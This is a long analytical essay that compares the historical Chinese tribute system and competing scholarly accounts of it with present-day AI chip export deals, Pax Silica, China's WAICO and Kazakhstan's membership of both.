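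Hideyoshi used the forms of tribute with Japan at the top. According to Chen, he told the king of Ryukyu to pay tribute in 1588, threatened Luzon in the Philippines with a punitive expedition in 1591 if it did not pay, and called on Taiwan to surrender in 1592. In the peace talks during his war in Korea, the go-betweens hid each ruler's terms from the other. Hideyoshi expected concessions, including a return of the tribute trade, while the Ming court believed he was asking to become a vassal and agreed to grant him a title without the trade. Ming envoys came to Osaka in 1596 and made him King of Japan, but he sent his armies back into Korea the following year. The patent of investiture survives intact in Osaka, although in the popular story he tore it up.

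Japan sent no tribute after the middle of the sixteenth century and still got Chinese goods. For about three hundred years, merchants and smugglers carried silk and books to Japan, and silver and copper to China.

### Ryukyu, and vassals with vassals of their own

From 1609 Ryukyu was subject to both China and the Japanese domain of Satsuma, and it hid its tie to Satsuma from China. Satsuma's officials knew about the king's tie to China and wanted it to continue because they profited from the trade. When Chinese envoys came to invest a king, the Japanese in the capital moved to a village out of sight, and Ryukyuans had instructions for explaining away any Japanese goods the visitors noticed. Some of the envoys seem to have guessed the truth. The shogun liked Ryukyu to look foreign, so its embassies to Edo, his capital, wore Chinese-style dress.

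Zhou writes in *The Particularity of Ancient China as an Empire* that Korea also paid tribute to both China and Japan. The Koreans would have denied paying tribute to Japan, because they thought of their embassies to the shogun as visits between equals. Kim's *Rethinking the Traditional East Asian Regional Order* (2017) describes their policy, which they called "serving the great" in dealings with China and "relations with neighbours" in dealings with Japan.

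Korea, Vietnam and Japan each set up smaller hierarchies, which Kim calls "semi-tribute" systems. Joseon received the Jurchens of Manchuria, the ancestors of the Manchus, and the Japanese lords of Tsushima as inferiors, and Vietnam treated smaller peoples around it the same way. After Satsuma subdued Ryukyu, the first Tokugawa shogun hoped that Siam, Cambodia, Luzon and the Vietnamese states would also send tribute. In Southeast Asia, rulers used their standing with China against each other. Ku describes how Malacca reported in 1419 that Siam was threatening it, and Siam dropped its planned attack after the Yongle emperor warned it. All these rulers adopted the forms of tribute because they found them useful, often for purposes that had little to do with honouring the emperor.

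### When there was more than one emperor

Between the tenth and thirteenth centuries China had no single emperor for its neighbours to honour. The Song dynasty shared what is now China with the Liao, founded by the Khitan people of the northern steppe, and later with the Jurchen Jin dynasty. Goryeo had to deal with all three. Chen lists nine courts to which it paid tribute between its founding in 918 and its fall.

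Goryeo's kings changed sides when they had to and bargained each time. When the Liao invaded in 993, the Korean negotiator Seo Hui agreed to break with the Song and use the Liao calendar, and in return Goryeo got land up to the Yalu River. It kept up some contact with the Song anyway. In 1019 it destroyed another Liao army, then went back to paying the Liao tribute. In 1071 it reopened relations with the Song, who hoped for an ally against the Liao. The Song poet and official Su Shi complained that the embassies were expensive and suspected that some of the gifts ended up with the Liao. Goryeo's outside option, a second power it could turn to, got it land from one emperor and gifts from the other, but also got it invaded.

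The Song also had to send the Liao 100,000 taels of silver and 200,000 bolts of silk a year under the Chanyuan treaty of 1005, and the two emperors addressed each other as brothers. The treaty described the payment as help with military expenses. When the Liao demanded more in 1042, the two sides argued over the amount and over the verb for the payment, because the Liao wanted one that an inferior would use. The peace lasted more than a century, though the Song never gave up its claim to sixteen northern prefectures under Liao rule, and tried at different times to take them by force or buy them back.

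The Jin exacted worse terms. In 1142 the Song emperor Gaozong accepted investiture from them, called himself their subject and paid 250,000 taels of silver and 250,000 bolts of silk a year, this time called tribute. About twenty years later, after another war, the Song emperor became the Jin emperor's nephew instead of his subject, and paid less. The forms of hierarchy therefore worked even when a Chinese emperor was the subordinate, which is evidence against the view that they depended on a belief in China's superiority.

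### Did they believe in it? Fairbank and Kang

Fairbank thought the system grew out of such a belief. In Ma's (2019) summary, the Chinese treated relations with other states as an extension of their own social order. Fairbank sorted foreigners by their closeness to Chinese culture: a Sinic zone of Korea, Vietnam, Ryukyu and at times Japan, an Inner Asian zone of nomads, and an outer zone of everybody else. His account is a good guide to what officials in Beijing wrote, and Smith (2013), in *Mapping China and the Question of a China-Centered Tributary System*, objects that critics of his generalisations have ignored his valuable work on how the institutions ran. But the account is a poor guide to why anyone else took part, since neither the Mongol chiefs nor the kings of Siam were Confucians.

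Lin (2023), in *Ruminations on the meaning and nature of ritual*, tries to repair this by using anthropology to read tribute as an exchange of gifts, which binds the two sides whether or not they agree on what the gifts mean. In 641 the Tang emperor Taizong married a princess to the king of Tibet. The marriage brought peace and raised both rulers' standing against their other rivals, though the Tibetans were not Confucian and had the military strength to insist on a bride. Lin's reading explains how such different partners could use the same ritual, but it explains less about why Japan stopped sending tribute.

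*East Asia Before the West* (2010), by the political scientist David Kang, makes the boldest modern case that the vassals accepted the system. Kang argues that Korea, Vietnam and Japan saw China's higher rank as legitimate because they shared its culture, and so hardly ever fought China or each other between 1368 and 1841. In *The Tributary System*, a special issue of the *Harvard Journal of Asiatic Studies*, Hendrik Spruyt contrasts this with a large body of political science in which a stable order depends on the material power of its leading state. If Kang is right, an order could outlast its leader's decline as long as its members still believed in it.

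*When Anti-Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism* (Hui 2018), a conference paper, disputes Kang's count of wars. Kang lists six major wars in the period and treats two of them, the Ming invasion of Vietnam and Hideyoshi's invasion of Korea, as wars between "Sinicized" states. He excludes the Manchu conquest of China, the Manchu invasions of Korea and the Qing conquest of Xinjiang because one side in each was nomadic. But the Manchus then ruled China for more than two and a half centuries, and Kang treats them as leaders of the Confucian world once they did. If the Manchus count as Sinicized throughout, the total rises from two to five, with only the Opium War left out. The Chinese military chronology that Kang used lists 831 campaigns for those years. Hui adds that respect for borders does not distinguish the Confucian states, because in 1571 the Mongol leader Altan Khan also promised to respect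 the Ming frontier.

Evidence from Southeast Asia also counts against Kang. *Hegemon and Instability* (2022) examines the region under the tribute system, and Ku, reviewing recent work, reports that Chinese hegemony was not enough to make it stable.

Kang's claim of a long peace partly holds after the recount. China and Vietnam fought no major war between 1427 and 1788, and China and Korea fought none after 1637. Hui is probably right that shared Confucian values did not produce this peace, because it lasted even though Koreans looked down on the Qing as barbarians for much of that time. Korea acted most clearly on its beliefs in 1636, when it refused to acknowledge Hong Taiji, and that refusal led to a war.

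### Power, and politics at home

Yuan-kang Wang, in *Harmony and War* (2011), argues that Confucian culture did little to restrain Chinese rulers, who expanded when they were strong and negotiated when they were weak. On this view, tribute was what a strong China could get from weaker neighbours. Much of the record fits. The Song bought peace from the Liao because it could not win, the early Ming claimed territory in northern Korea and annexed Vietnam, and King Injo of Korea knelt to the Qing emperor in 1637 because he had lost the war.

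Zhou finds more restraint than Wang's view allows. In 965 the Song founder's armies took Sichuan, and a general wanted to go on to attack Dali, a kingdom in what is now Yunnan. The emperor drew a line on the map with a jade paperweight and said the land beyond it was not his. The Ming founder left his descendants a list of countries not to attack without cause, including Korea, Vietnam, Siam and Ryukyu, and told them to stay on guard against the northern nomads instead. Wang could reply that the Ming founder was making a practical calculation, because he said the land in such places would not support an occupation and the people would be hard to govern. His son, the Yongle emperor, invaded Vietnam only eight years after his father's death. Korea in 1636 is again the harder case for Wang, because a weak state defied a strong one out of loyalty to a third that could no longer protect it.

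Ji-Young Lee argues that vassal rulers accepted or refused the emperor's recognition according to what it did for them at home. Mạc Đăng Dung had seized his throne and needed to keep a rival family from getting Ming support. Injo had come to power in a coup in 1623 and wanted the Ming to confirm him. Yoshimitsu's successors found his royal title embarrassing. Lin finds the explanation persuasive because Korea and the Qing both spent heavily on rites that made neither of them money. It works less well for quiet years, when Korean kings sent embassies even though nobody was contesting the throne. Ming recognition also didn't always decide who became king. The Ming repeatedly refused to confirm the Korean prince Gwanghaegun as heir because he was a younger son, but he took the throne in 1608 anyway.

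Ritual could help a whole state as well as its ruler. *Diplomatic ritual as a power resource* uses ritual to explain how Korea survived beside China for over two thousand years without annexation. That overstates Korea's good fortune, since Han emperors governed the north of the peninsula directly and the Mongols made a large part of it a province. The argument is stronger for Joseon. Song Nianshen finds that when Joseon and China quarrelled, they usually reaffirmed their duties to each other, and the emperor then gave up some practical interest, which could include land, to keep the hierarchy.

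### Zhou's game

*Equilibrium Analysis of the Tributary System* (2011), also by Zhou, leaves belief aside and models each side as weighing only gains and losses. China can conciliate its neighbour with gifts, trade and titles, or send a punitive expedition. The neighbour can submit, at least in name, or harass the border. Zhou assumes that China is the stronger side and that its aims are mainly defensive while its government is stable. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. According to the National Interest's *China Is Capitalizing on the West's Mayhem* (2019), China conciliates and the neighbour submits in this equilibrium.

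The numbers in this table are invented. Only their order matters within a single year, but their sizes affect the two-year sum further down and the one-in-three threshold derived from it.

| | Neighbour submits | Neighbour raids |
|---|---|---|
| China conciliates | China 3, neighbour 3 | China 0, neighbour 2 |
| China sends an expedition | China 1, neighbour −3 | China 1, neighbour −4 |

In the top-left cell, China conciliates and the neighbour submits. Neither side gains by changing its choice, because China would drop from 3 to 1 by sending an army and the neighbour would drop from 3 to 2 by raiding. If raiding an unresisting China were worth 5 to the neighbour instead of 2, the neighbour would raid. China would then do better to send an expedition (1 rather than 0), and the neighbour would then do better to submit (−3 rather than −4). China would return to conciliation because armies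 are expensive, and the neighbour would be tempted to raid again. No pair of choices would be stable, so the cycle would repeat. Song Nianshen describes Zhou's model as one of alternating cycles.

Fear of the next expedition can keep a neighbour from raiding. With the same numbers, a neighbour that submits for two years gets 6. If it raids in the first year, it gets 5 that year, then −3 in the second year if an army comes or 3 if none does. Raiding is the better choice only if the neighbour thinks the chance of an expedition is below one in three. Nominal submission therefore depends on how much China offers and how likely it seems to react, and a court that never punishes anyone has to offer more.

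Some of the history follows this pattern. After Koguryo, a kingdom in Manchuria and northern Korea, raided the Sui frontier in 598, the emperor sent 300,000 troops. (The National Interest misdates this to 1388.) Koguryo paid tribute for three years, then once in the next twelve. Burma alternated between raiding Yunnan and sending tribute. Altan Khan gained more from raiding, which won him better terms when he submitted. He raided as far as the outskirts of Beijing in 1550, and in 1571 the Ming gave him a title and opened border markets. The frontier was much calmer afterward.

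In his reply to Zhou, Song Nianshen makes four criticisms, including that the game-theoretic model focuses on conflict, which was rare, and neglects what kept the peace in between. He attributes that peace largely to the steady circulation of goods and ideas, as in the Mongol border markets and the trade with Japan, which went on for centuries without a tribute relation for the model to cover.

The model also has only two players. Goryeo's choices made sense only because it could choose among the Song, Liao and Jin dynasties, and Joseon's tie to the Ming was primarily a security alliance against third parties. The model leaves out domestic politics too. The Qianlong emperor answered Burma's raids with far more force than his predecessors had. The scholar Song attributes this to a change in Yunnan's borderland, where the emperor's father had replaced native chiefs with appointed officials,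 so the raids now struck an ordinary part of the empire.

The word "harassment" gives a Chinese official's view of a frontier quarrel. The Burmese might well have said that China was harassing them.

The last and most damaging complaint is about evidence. Zhou says that Gwanghaegun lost his throne in 1623 because he failed in his duty to support the Ming against the Manchus, and that his fate deterred later kings from the same mistake. Song checked the Korean annals and found that the entry on the coup doesn't mention the Ming. The edict issued the next day to justify the coup does mention them, but in a list of charges that also includes murdering his brothers, imprisoning the queen dowager, building palaces at the people's expense and imposing heavy taxes. A rival faction overthrew Gwanghaegun, a concubine's son, and used his foreign policy as an excuse. Later Korean kings continued to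 balance China against other powers whenever they needed to.

Kim complains that Zhou's system is "without soul" because it leaves out shared norms. A model of incentives can leave them out if it predicts well, and Zhou's predicts border raids better than it predicts coups.

### Was there a system at all?

In *The Tenacious Tributary System* (2015), Perdue, a historian of the Qing frontier, rejects the question that Fairbank, Kang and Zhou all try to answer. He regards the "tribute system" as an invention of Western scholars. The Chinese word *gong*, which they translate as tribute, meant an exchange of gifts in return for favours. Perdue compares this exchange to a pidgin, a simplified language that lets traders do business without sharing a culture. The emperor and his advisers might indulge in "cosmological bluster", but the other side attached its own meanings to the exchange.

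Joshua Van Lieu, a historian of Korea who also wrote for the Harvard journal's special issue, traces the idea to Western writers of the late nineteenth century who were arguing about whether Korea was independent. Seward's dispatch on Ryukyu arose from a similar dispute in the same years. The investiture papers he enclosed were genuine, but in 1879 the Qing had strong reason to present an old ceremonial tie as a firm claim to the islands.

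Hui goes too far in saying historians agree that the neighbours did not accept the Chinese definition of the hierarchy. Chen defends the system by pointing out that Korea, Vietnam and Ryukyu used it for a very long time, but their use of its forms doesn't show what they thought of them. Song Nianshen would keep the hierarchy but rename it *zongfan*, an old Chinese term that likens the emperor to the senior line of a family and the vassals to junior lines that shield it. Kim splits the system into parts. A few states had investiture, tribute and mutual defence together. Others took investiture without the shared culture or the defence, others sent tribute without investiture, and some, eventually including Japan, only traded. Kim's version is the most useful for comparison because it makes people say which vassal they mean.

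### Which account to use

Suppose someone argues that tribute kept East Asia at peace, that access deals are a kind of tribute, and that states sharing one supplier's AI will therefore be at peace with each other. For the analogy to pass the test, hierarchy and peace must have been connected in the Chinese case. Kang says they were. Hui disputes both the peace and its cause, and Wang would attribute the peace to Chinese power. However closely the deals resemble tribute, the prediction about AI can be no firmer than Kang's reading of the Ming and Qing. The same limit applies to predictions based on Yuen Foong Khong's version of the model, which puts the United States at the centre. People who use the analogy are taking a side in this dispute among historians, usually without noticing it.

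| Account | What kept a vassal in | Fits best | Fits worst | What follows for an access deal, if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairbank, Kang | Belief that the rank was legitimate | Korea under the Ming | Korea under the early Qing | A partner that shares the supplier's values will stay when staying is costly |
| Wang | China's greater power | The Song under the Jin | Korea in 1636 | The terms will change when the balance of power does |
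| Ji-Young Lee | The ruler's needs at home | Mạc Đăng Dung | Korean embassies in quiet years | A government under challenge will value recognition most, and its successor may repudiate the deal |
| Zhou | Rewards, and fear of punishment | Altan Khan | The Korean coup of 1623 | Compliance will last while the benefits and the risk of detection outweigh the gain from cheating |
| Perdue, Hui | Convenience, with private meanings | Ryukyu after 1609 | Korea in 1636 | A signing ceremony says little about what the partner intends |

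For a government weighing a deal, Ji-Young Lee is the best guide to why it or its neighbours might want one. Zhou's game is the best guide to how long the parties will keep the terms, provided it includes the other suppliers as players, as Song Nianshen insists. Wang's account is useful for planning for when things go badly. Kang's should carry weight only where a partner has already kept its commitments despite real hardship, as Korea did with the Ming, and the record contains few such cases.

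One inference holds whichever account is used. For centuries Vietnam's rulers called themselves kings when writing to China and emperors at home, and apart from an occasional scandal China let them. The Chinese emperor wanted homage, which he could see from Beijing. A supplier that wants only public deference can probably get it without checking what its partner does at home. If it wants the partner's networks free of its rival's equipment, it will have to send inspectors.

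## How states obtain chips and computing power: tiers, bilateral deals and rival coalitions

American officials can ask to inspect chips in another country because US export law still applies to the chips after they leave the United States. Congress gave the Commerce Department this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

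### How an American licence reaches a foreign buyer

Nvidia designs its processors in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. A company in Abu Dhabi cannot avoid American export rules by ordering them straight from Taiwan. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, and nearly every leading factory uses such tools.

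Whether the sale needs a licence depends on the chip's power and where the buyer is. BIS measures power by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. BIS's main 2023 threshold is 4,800. A seller needs a licence to send a chip above that threshold to China or several dozen other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan, or to supply one to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world.

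The seller applies for a licence, naming the buyer, the location and the intended use. Commerce consults the State, Defense and Energy departments and may attach conditions, such as regular reports, inspections or limits on who can use the machines. If the Abu Dhabi company later wants to resell the chips to a firm in a third country where a licence is required, it must get American permission again. American prosecutors may have trouble reaching a foreign buyer who breaks the terms, but BIS can bar that buyer from all American technology. For a firm that plans to run on Nvidia chips for a decade, losing access is probably a worse penalty than prosecution.

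When governments negotiated the deals of 2025, export rules did not ordinarily count renting out time on a chip as an export, so a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. Because of this gap, American negotiators cared about who ran a data centre and who its customers were, as well as where the chips were.

### Three tiers, for four months

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to replace much of this case-by-case bargaining with a public ranking of countries. BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, and its main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May.

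Eighteen close allies could import chips more or less freely: ten members of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. States under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get almost nothing. Most of the world fell in between, including Israel, India, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland and the Gulf monarchies.

Each country in the middle group had a cap through 2027 of 790 million points on the scale described above, equal to about 50,000 H100 chips. A government that reached a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count toward the cap. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for larger allowances of their own.

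Big cloud companies from the allied countries could also build in the middle group under a single authorisation, as long as they kept to fixed proportions. An American company with a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and the eighteen allies together, and could have put no more than 70,000 in any one middle country. The computing power that Poland could get through Microsoft therefore depended partly on how much Microsoft built in the United States.

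On 13 May 2025, two days before the framework's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told BIS officers not to enforce it. The administration objected that the framework burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Seventeen EU members had been in the middle group, and the European Commission had complained immediately. An interviewee told Al Jazeera that the framework was also controversial because earlier American controls had covered technology with direct military uses, while this one affected allies' commercial dealings.

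One advantage of the framework was that a government in the middle group could look up its allowance and the conditions for raising it. After the framework ended, the Gulf and many other countries still needed licences but no longer had a published allowance, so each government had to negotiate how many chips it could have and on what terms.

### The Gulf deals

The Gulf monarchies were well placed to negotiate because they had money, cheap energy and leaders whom Trump wanted to see. He arrived in Riyadh on the day BIS dropped the framework and was in Abu Dhabi two days later.

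The Emirati plan is a data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building it, and American companies are to operate much of it and sell cloud services to the region. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI, Oracle and others. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia the buyer is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in the week of Trump's visit.

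The White House said that in return the Emirates would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. They would also bring their national security rules closer to America's, with protections against the diversion of chips. The Emirates had already pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion and raised the figure to nearly $1 trillion in November, when the crown prince visited Washington. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

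Approvals for the chips came months after the announcements. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the American and Emirati governments had a preliminary agreement on up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the Emirates, a fifth of them for G42. Bloomberg reported in October that the first approvals under the deal, matched to Emirati investment, went to American operators but not to G42. The Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and Humain in November.

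| Date | Recipient | Chips | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Emirates, all operators | Up to 500,000 a year | Preliminary agreement |
| May 2025 | Humain | 18,000 Nvidia GB300s | First phase of an announced purchase |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the Emirates | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Licensed |
| November 2025 | Microsoft in the Emirates | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Already acquired, under earlier licences |
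| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Authorised |
| November 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Authorised |

The A100 is a much older and weaker chip than the GB300, so Microsoft's figure of 60,400 represents far fewer new processors. Only Microsoft's figure of 21,500 counts processors that a company already had. The authorisations for G42 and Humain set a maximum on what they may buy, and G42's was about a third of the 100,000 a year that the preliminary agreement would have given it. The investment pledges are just as imprecise, because they run for years and include money the Gulf funds might have put into American companies anyway. Each side has so far given the other much less than the headline figures, and each can slow down if the other does.

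G42 has tried to speed up its side by offering to be monitored. In February 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, the company proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The system would use cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits, and G42 presented it as a blueprint for other countries. This is a company's description of its own product, but the incentive is plausible, because if a lack of trust limits the supply of chips, a buyer gains by making it harder for itself to cheat.

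Emirati officials describe this as collaboration rather than submission. In June 2026 Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that the goal was "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He also argued that the United States needs other countries to use its technology to keep its position in the world, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). The argument has some merit, since American firms want the Gulf's money and electricity, but the Emirates cannot get equally good chips elsewhere.

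### Selling the whole package, and taking a share

The Trump administration also set out to make American technology the default for countries without the Gulf's bargaining power. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme to export a "full-stack" American AI package, and in October the department asked companies how it should work.

Under the order, groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data-centre storage, cloud services and networking with data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. Each proposal must name the target countries and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. Commerce chooses the best proposals, and government lenders can then support them with loans, guarantees or equity. The companies still need export licences. One stated aim is to make other countries less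 dependent on the technology of America's adversaries. A government that takes the package gets a working system without having to assemble one. If the parts are built for each other, it will find it hard to replace one of them with a Chinese product later.

The administration has been willing to allow chip sales to China itself for a share of the revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in exchange for licences. The companies had designed these weakened models to fit under earlier limits. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same processing score, which is more than three times the 2023 threshold.

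Lawyers pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 the administration put a 25 percent tariff on imports of a narrow class of chips that includes the H200. These chips come from Taiwan and must be tested in the United States before they go to China, so the government can collect its share when they are imported. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips, so permission to sell does not guarantee much revenue.

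### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest thing to an American AI bloc. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, runs it. Its aim is to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models, and make it less dependent on China.

Members sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is about a page and a half long. The signatories recognise the importance of reliable supply chains, encourage joint projects and express belief in private enterprise. They also see a need to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They come closest to promising chips when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The text sets no quantities or dates, and it has no provisions on dues, voting, penalties,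 leaving or joining other bodies.

Seven states signed at the first summit: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to the Australian Government's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the Emirates as signatories, probably because their representatives attended. Qatar, the Emirates and India signed early in 2026. Nine more parties, including Kazakhstan and the European Union, joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives the same date for the EU. Italy joined in July.

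Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two counts agree if Taiwan takes part without having signed. Bean also reports the criticism that membership is inconsistent because Canada and Mexico are missing.

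Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results. He names an AI training programme with Stanford University and an industrial zone in the Philippines that still needs firm private partners. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal agencies, could not establish in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) how much of this money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The expected co-investors are SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the Emirates, so some members would pay into the fund as well as hope to draw on it.

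The most concrete project is in Panama, where the department wants an AI system to check cargo records and speed trusted shipments through customs. The system could also help catch smuggled chips. The department invited bids on 12 August, closed the competition eight days later and capped each award at $50 million. (Bean's figure of $50 billion must be a mistake.) Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner by mid-November.

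Countries outside Pax Silica could sign the less demanding *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms that 35 countries and regions signed it at the June summit. The signatories support regulation that favours innovation and plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips. They also hope to widen access to computing power and advance both open and closed models. They will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", which suggests that some allies want to join the American package as sellers. The statement does not mention China, and signatories are not asked to give anything up.

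### The letter about picking sides

Within two months, American officials were preparing to ask the signatories for more than they had agreed to. On 14 August 2026 Reuters quoted from an undated State Department draft letter to all 35 (Martina, 2026, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*). According to the draft, signing the Pax Silica declaration is "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and cannot be combined with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

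This is exclusivity, a condition that a partner may not also join or buy from the rival power, and it appears in neither document the countries had signed. The penalty would be exclusion from Pax Silica. According to Martina, members have access to shared investment opportunities, while those who signed only the AI Opportunity Statement have made a symbolic commitment. Countries outside Pax Silica therefore had little reason to fear the threat, unless they also read it as a hint about export licences, which the draft as reported does not mention.

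It is not publicly known whether the State Department sent the letter. Reuters could not find out when it would go or whether officials would change it, and the department declined to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents. A week later, *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), in The Times of Central Asia, noted that the department had not publicly adopted the position. In September, *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, said Kazakhstan was reportedly being asked to choose between the two bodies, though this may only restate the Reuters story. Kazakhstan was the only country to which the letter clearly applied, and in late October it still belonged to both. If Washington did send the letter, it had not carried out the threat by then.

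It has since built a smaller group inside the larger one. On 15 November 2026, ten governments (the original seven plus India, Qatar and the Emirates) signed the San Francisco Declaration at what the State Department called a founders' retreat. They proposed working groups on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. According to Bureaucracy Times, the declaration covers economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers, again without naming China. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same ten signatories.

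Kazakhstan was not among the ten. Its absence is weak evidence of punishment, because the EU and Italy were also absent and all three had joined in the summer. It does suggest that Washington may find it easier to give its favourites more than to expel anyone.

### China's organisation

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a founding agreement and a headquarters in Shanghai, so it looks more like a conventional international body than Pax Silica does. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. Its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

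By mid-August nine more states had joined, bringing the total to 38, the latest public count (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, relying on the South China Morning Post). None of the states added up to October can have come from Pax Silica, because Kazakhstan was still the only state in both groups.

The doctrine behind WAICO is digital sovereignty. In a position paper released on 23 July and taken to a UN meeting on information security, China wrote that states "should respect each other's digital sovereignty" and may choose their own path in developing digital technology. The idea goes back at least to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which asked states to respect other countries' sovereignty when they supply AI abroad. Xi Jinping made a similar appeal in Shanghai, where he called AI development a symphony of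 international cooperation and warned against monopoly by a single country.

The doctrine suits governments that want to deal with both sides, because a state with the right to choose its own path can presumably choose an American supplier for part of it. It also helps China, which has fewer advanced chips to offer and would do badly if every country had to pick one complete system. But it does not oblige China to supply anything. Martina reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, which would be awkward for an organisation that Xi launched while promoting China's open-weight technology.

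Members still receive only modest benefits. The main figure in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, is 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years. If the 38 members took all of them, each would get about 26 a year. The article calls the American letter coercive and contrasts it with Chinese openness, as one would expect from its publisher. But its prediction that most countries will resist being forced to choose sides fits the stated aims of the Gulf states and Kazakhstan.

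Some of the competition is over who hosts the institutions and writes the rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's wish to build alternative institutions for governing AI, at a time when the G7 and the United Nations were also meeting on the subject. A state that joins WAICO may want a vote or a seat there more than training places.

### Kazakhstan in both

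Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. The fullest account of its reasons is *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an October 2026 article by Assel Bitabar for the British defence institute RUSI.

AI has become a national project in Kazakhstan. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev set up a council on AI in May 2025 and devoted his annual address to the subject that September. Ten days later came a ministry under a deputy prime minister, followed by an AI law in January 2026 and a strategy to 2029 in June. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports, and governments have been trying to diversify for decades. According to Bitabar, the state wants AI to improve its own workings and to become an export industry, but cannot make the technology for either purpose.

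Kazakhstan's most important supplies come from the United States. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because the government had to wait for an American licence. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal and power town. The minister expects the site to have 100,000 Nvidia processors and a total investment of $10 billion. Construction has begun, and he plans to bring 186 megawatts into service in 2027. That would be roughly enough for all 100,000 processors if each needs about two kilowatts, including cooling. Google Cloud has also agreed to run a node in the capital, Astana.

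The two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use Meta's open weights. Chinese companies supply parts of several layers of the system, though the full extent is harder to measure.

Tokayev also got different things from the two signings. His AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed for Pax Silica in Washington, but Tokayev went to Shanghai himself. There he stood at Xi's right in the group photograph, sat beside him and spoke second, before two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general. Organisers settle such arrangements in advance, as Bitabar notes. Tokayev opened his speech in Mandarin and told the conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. He also offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana, according to The Times of Central Asia.

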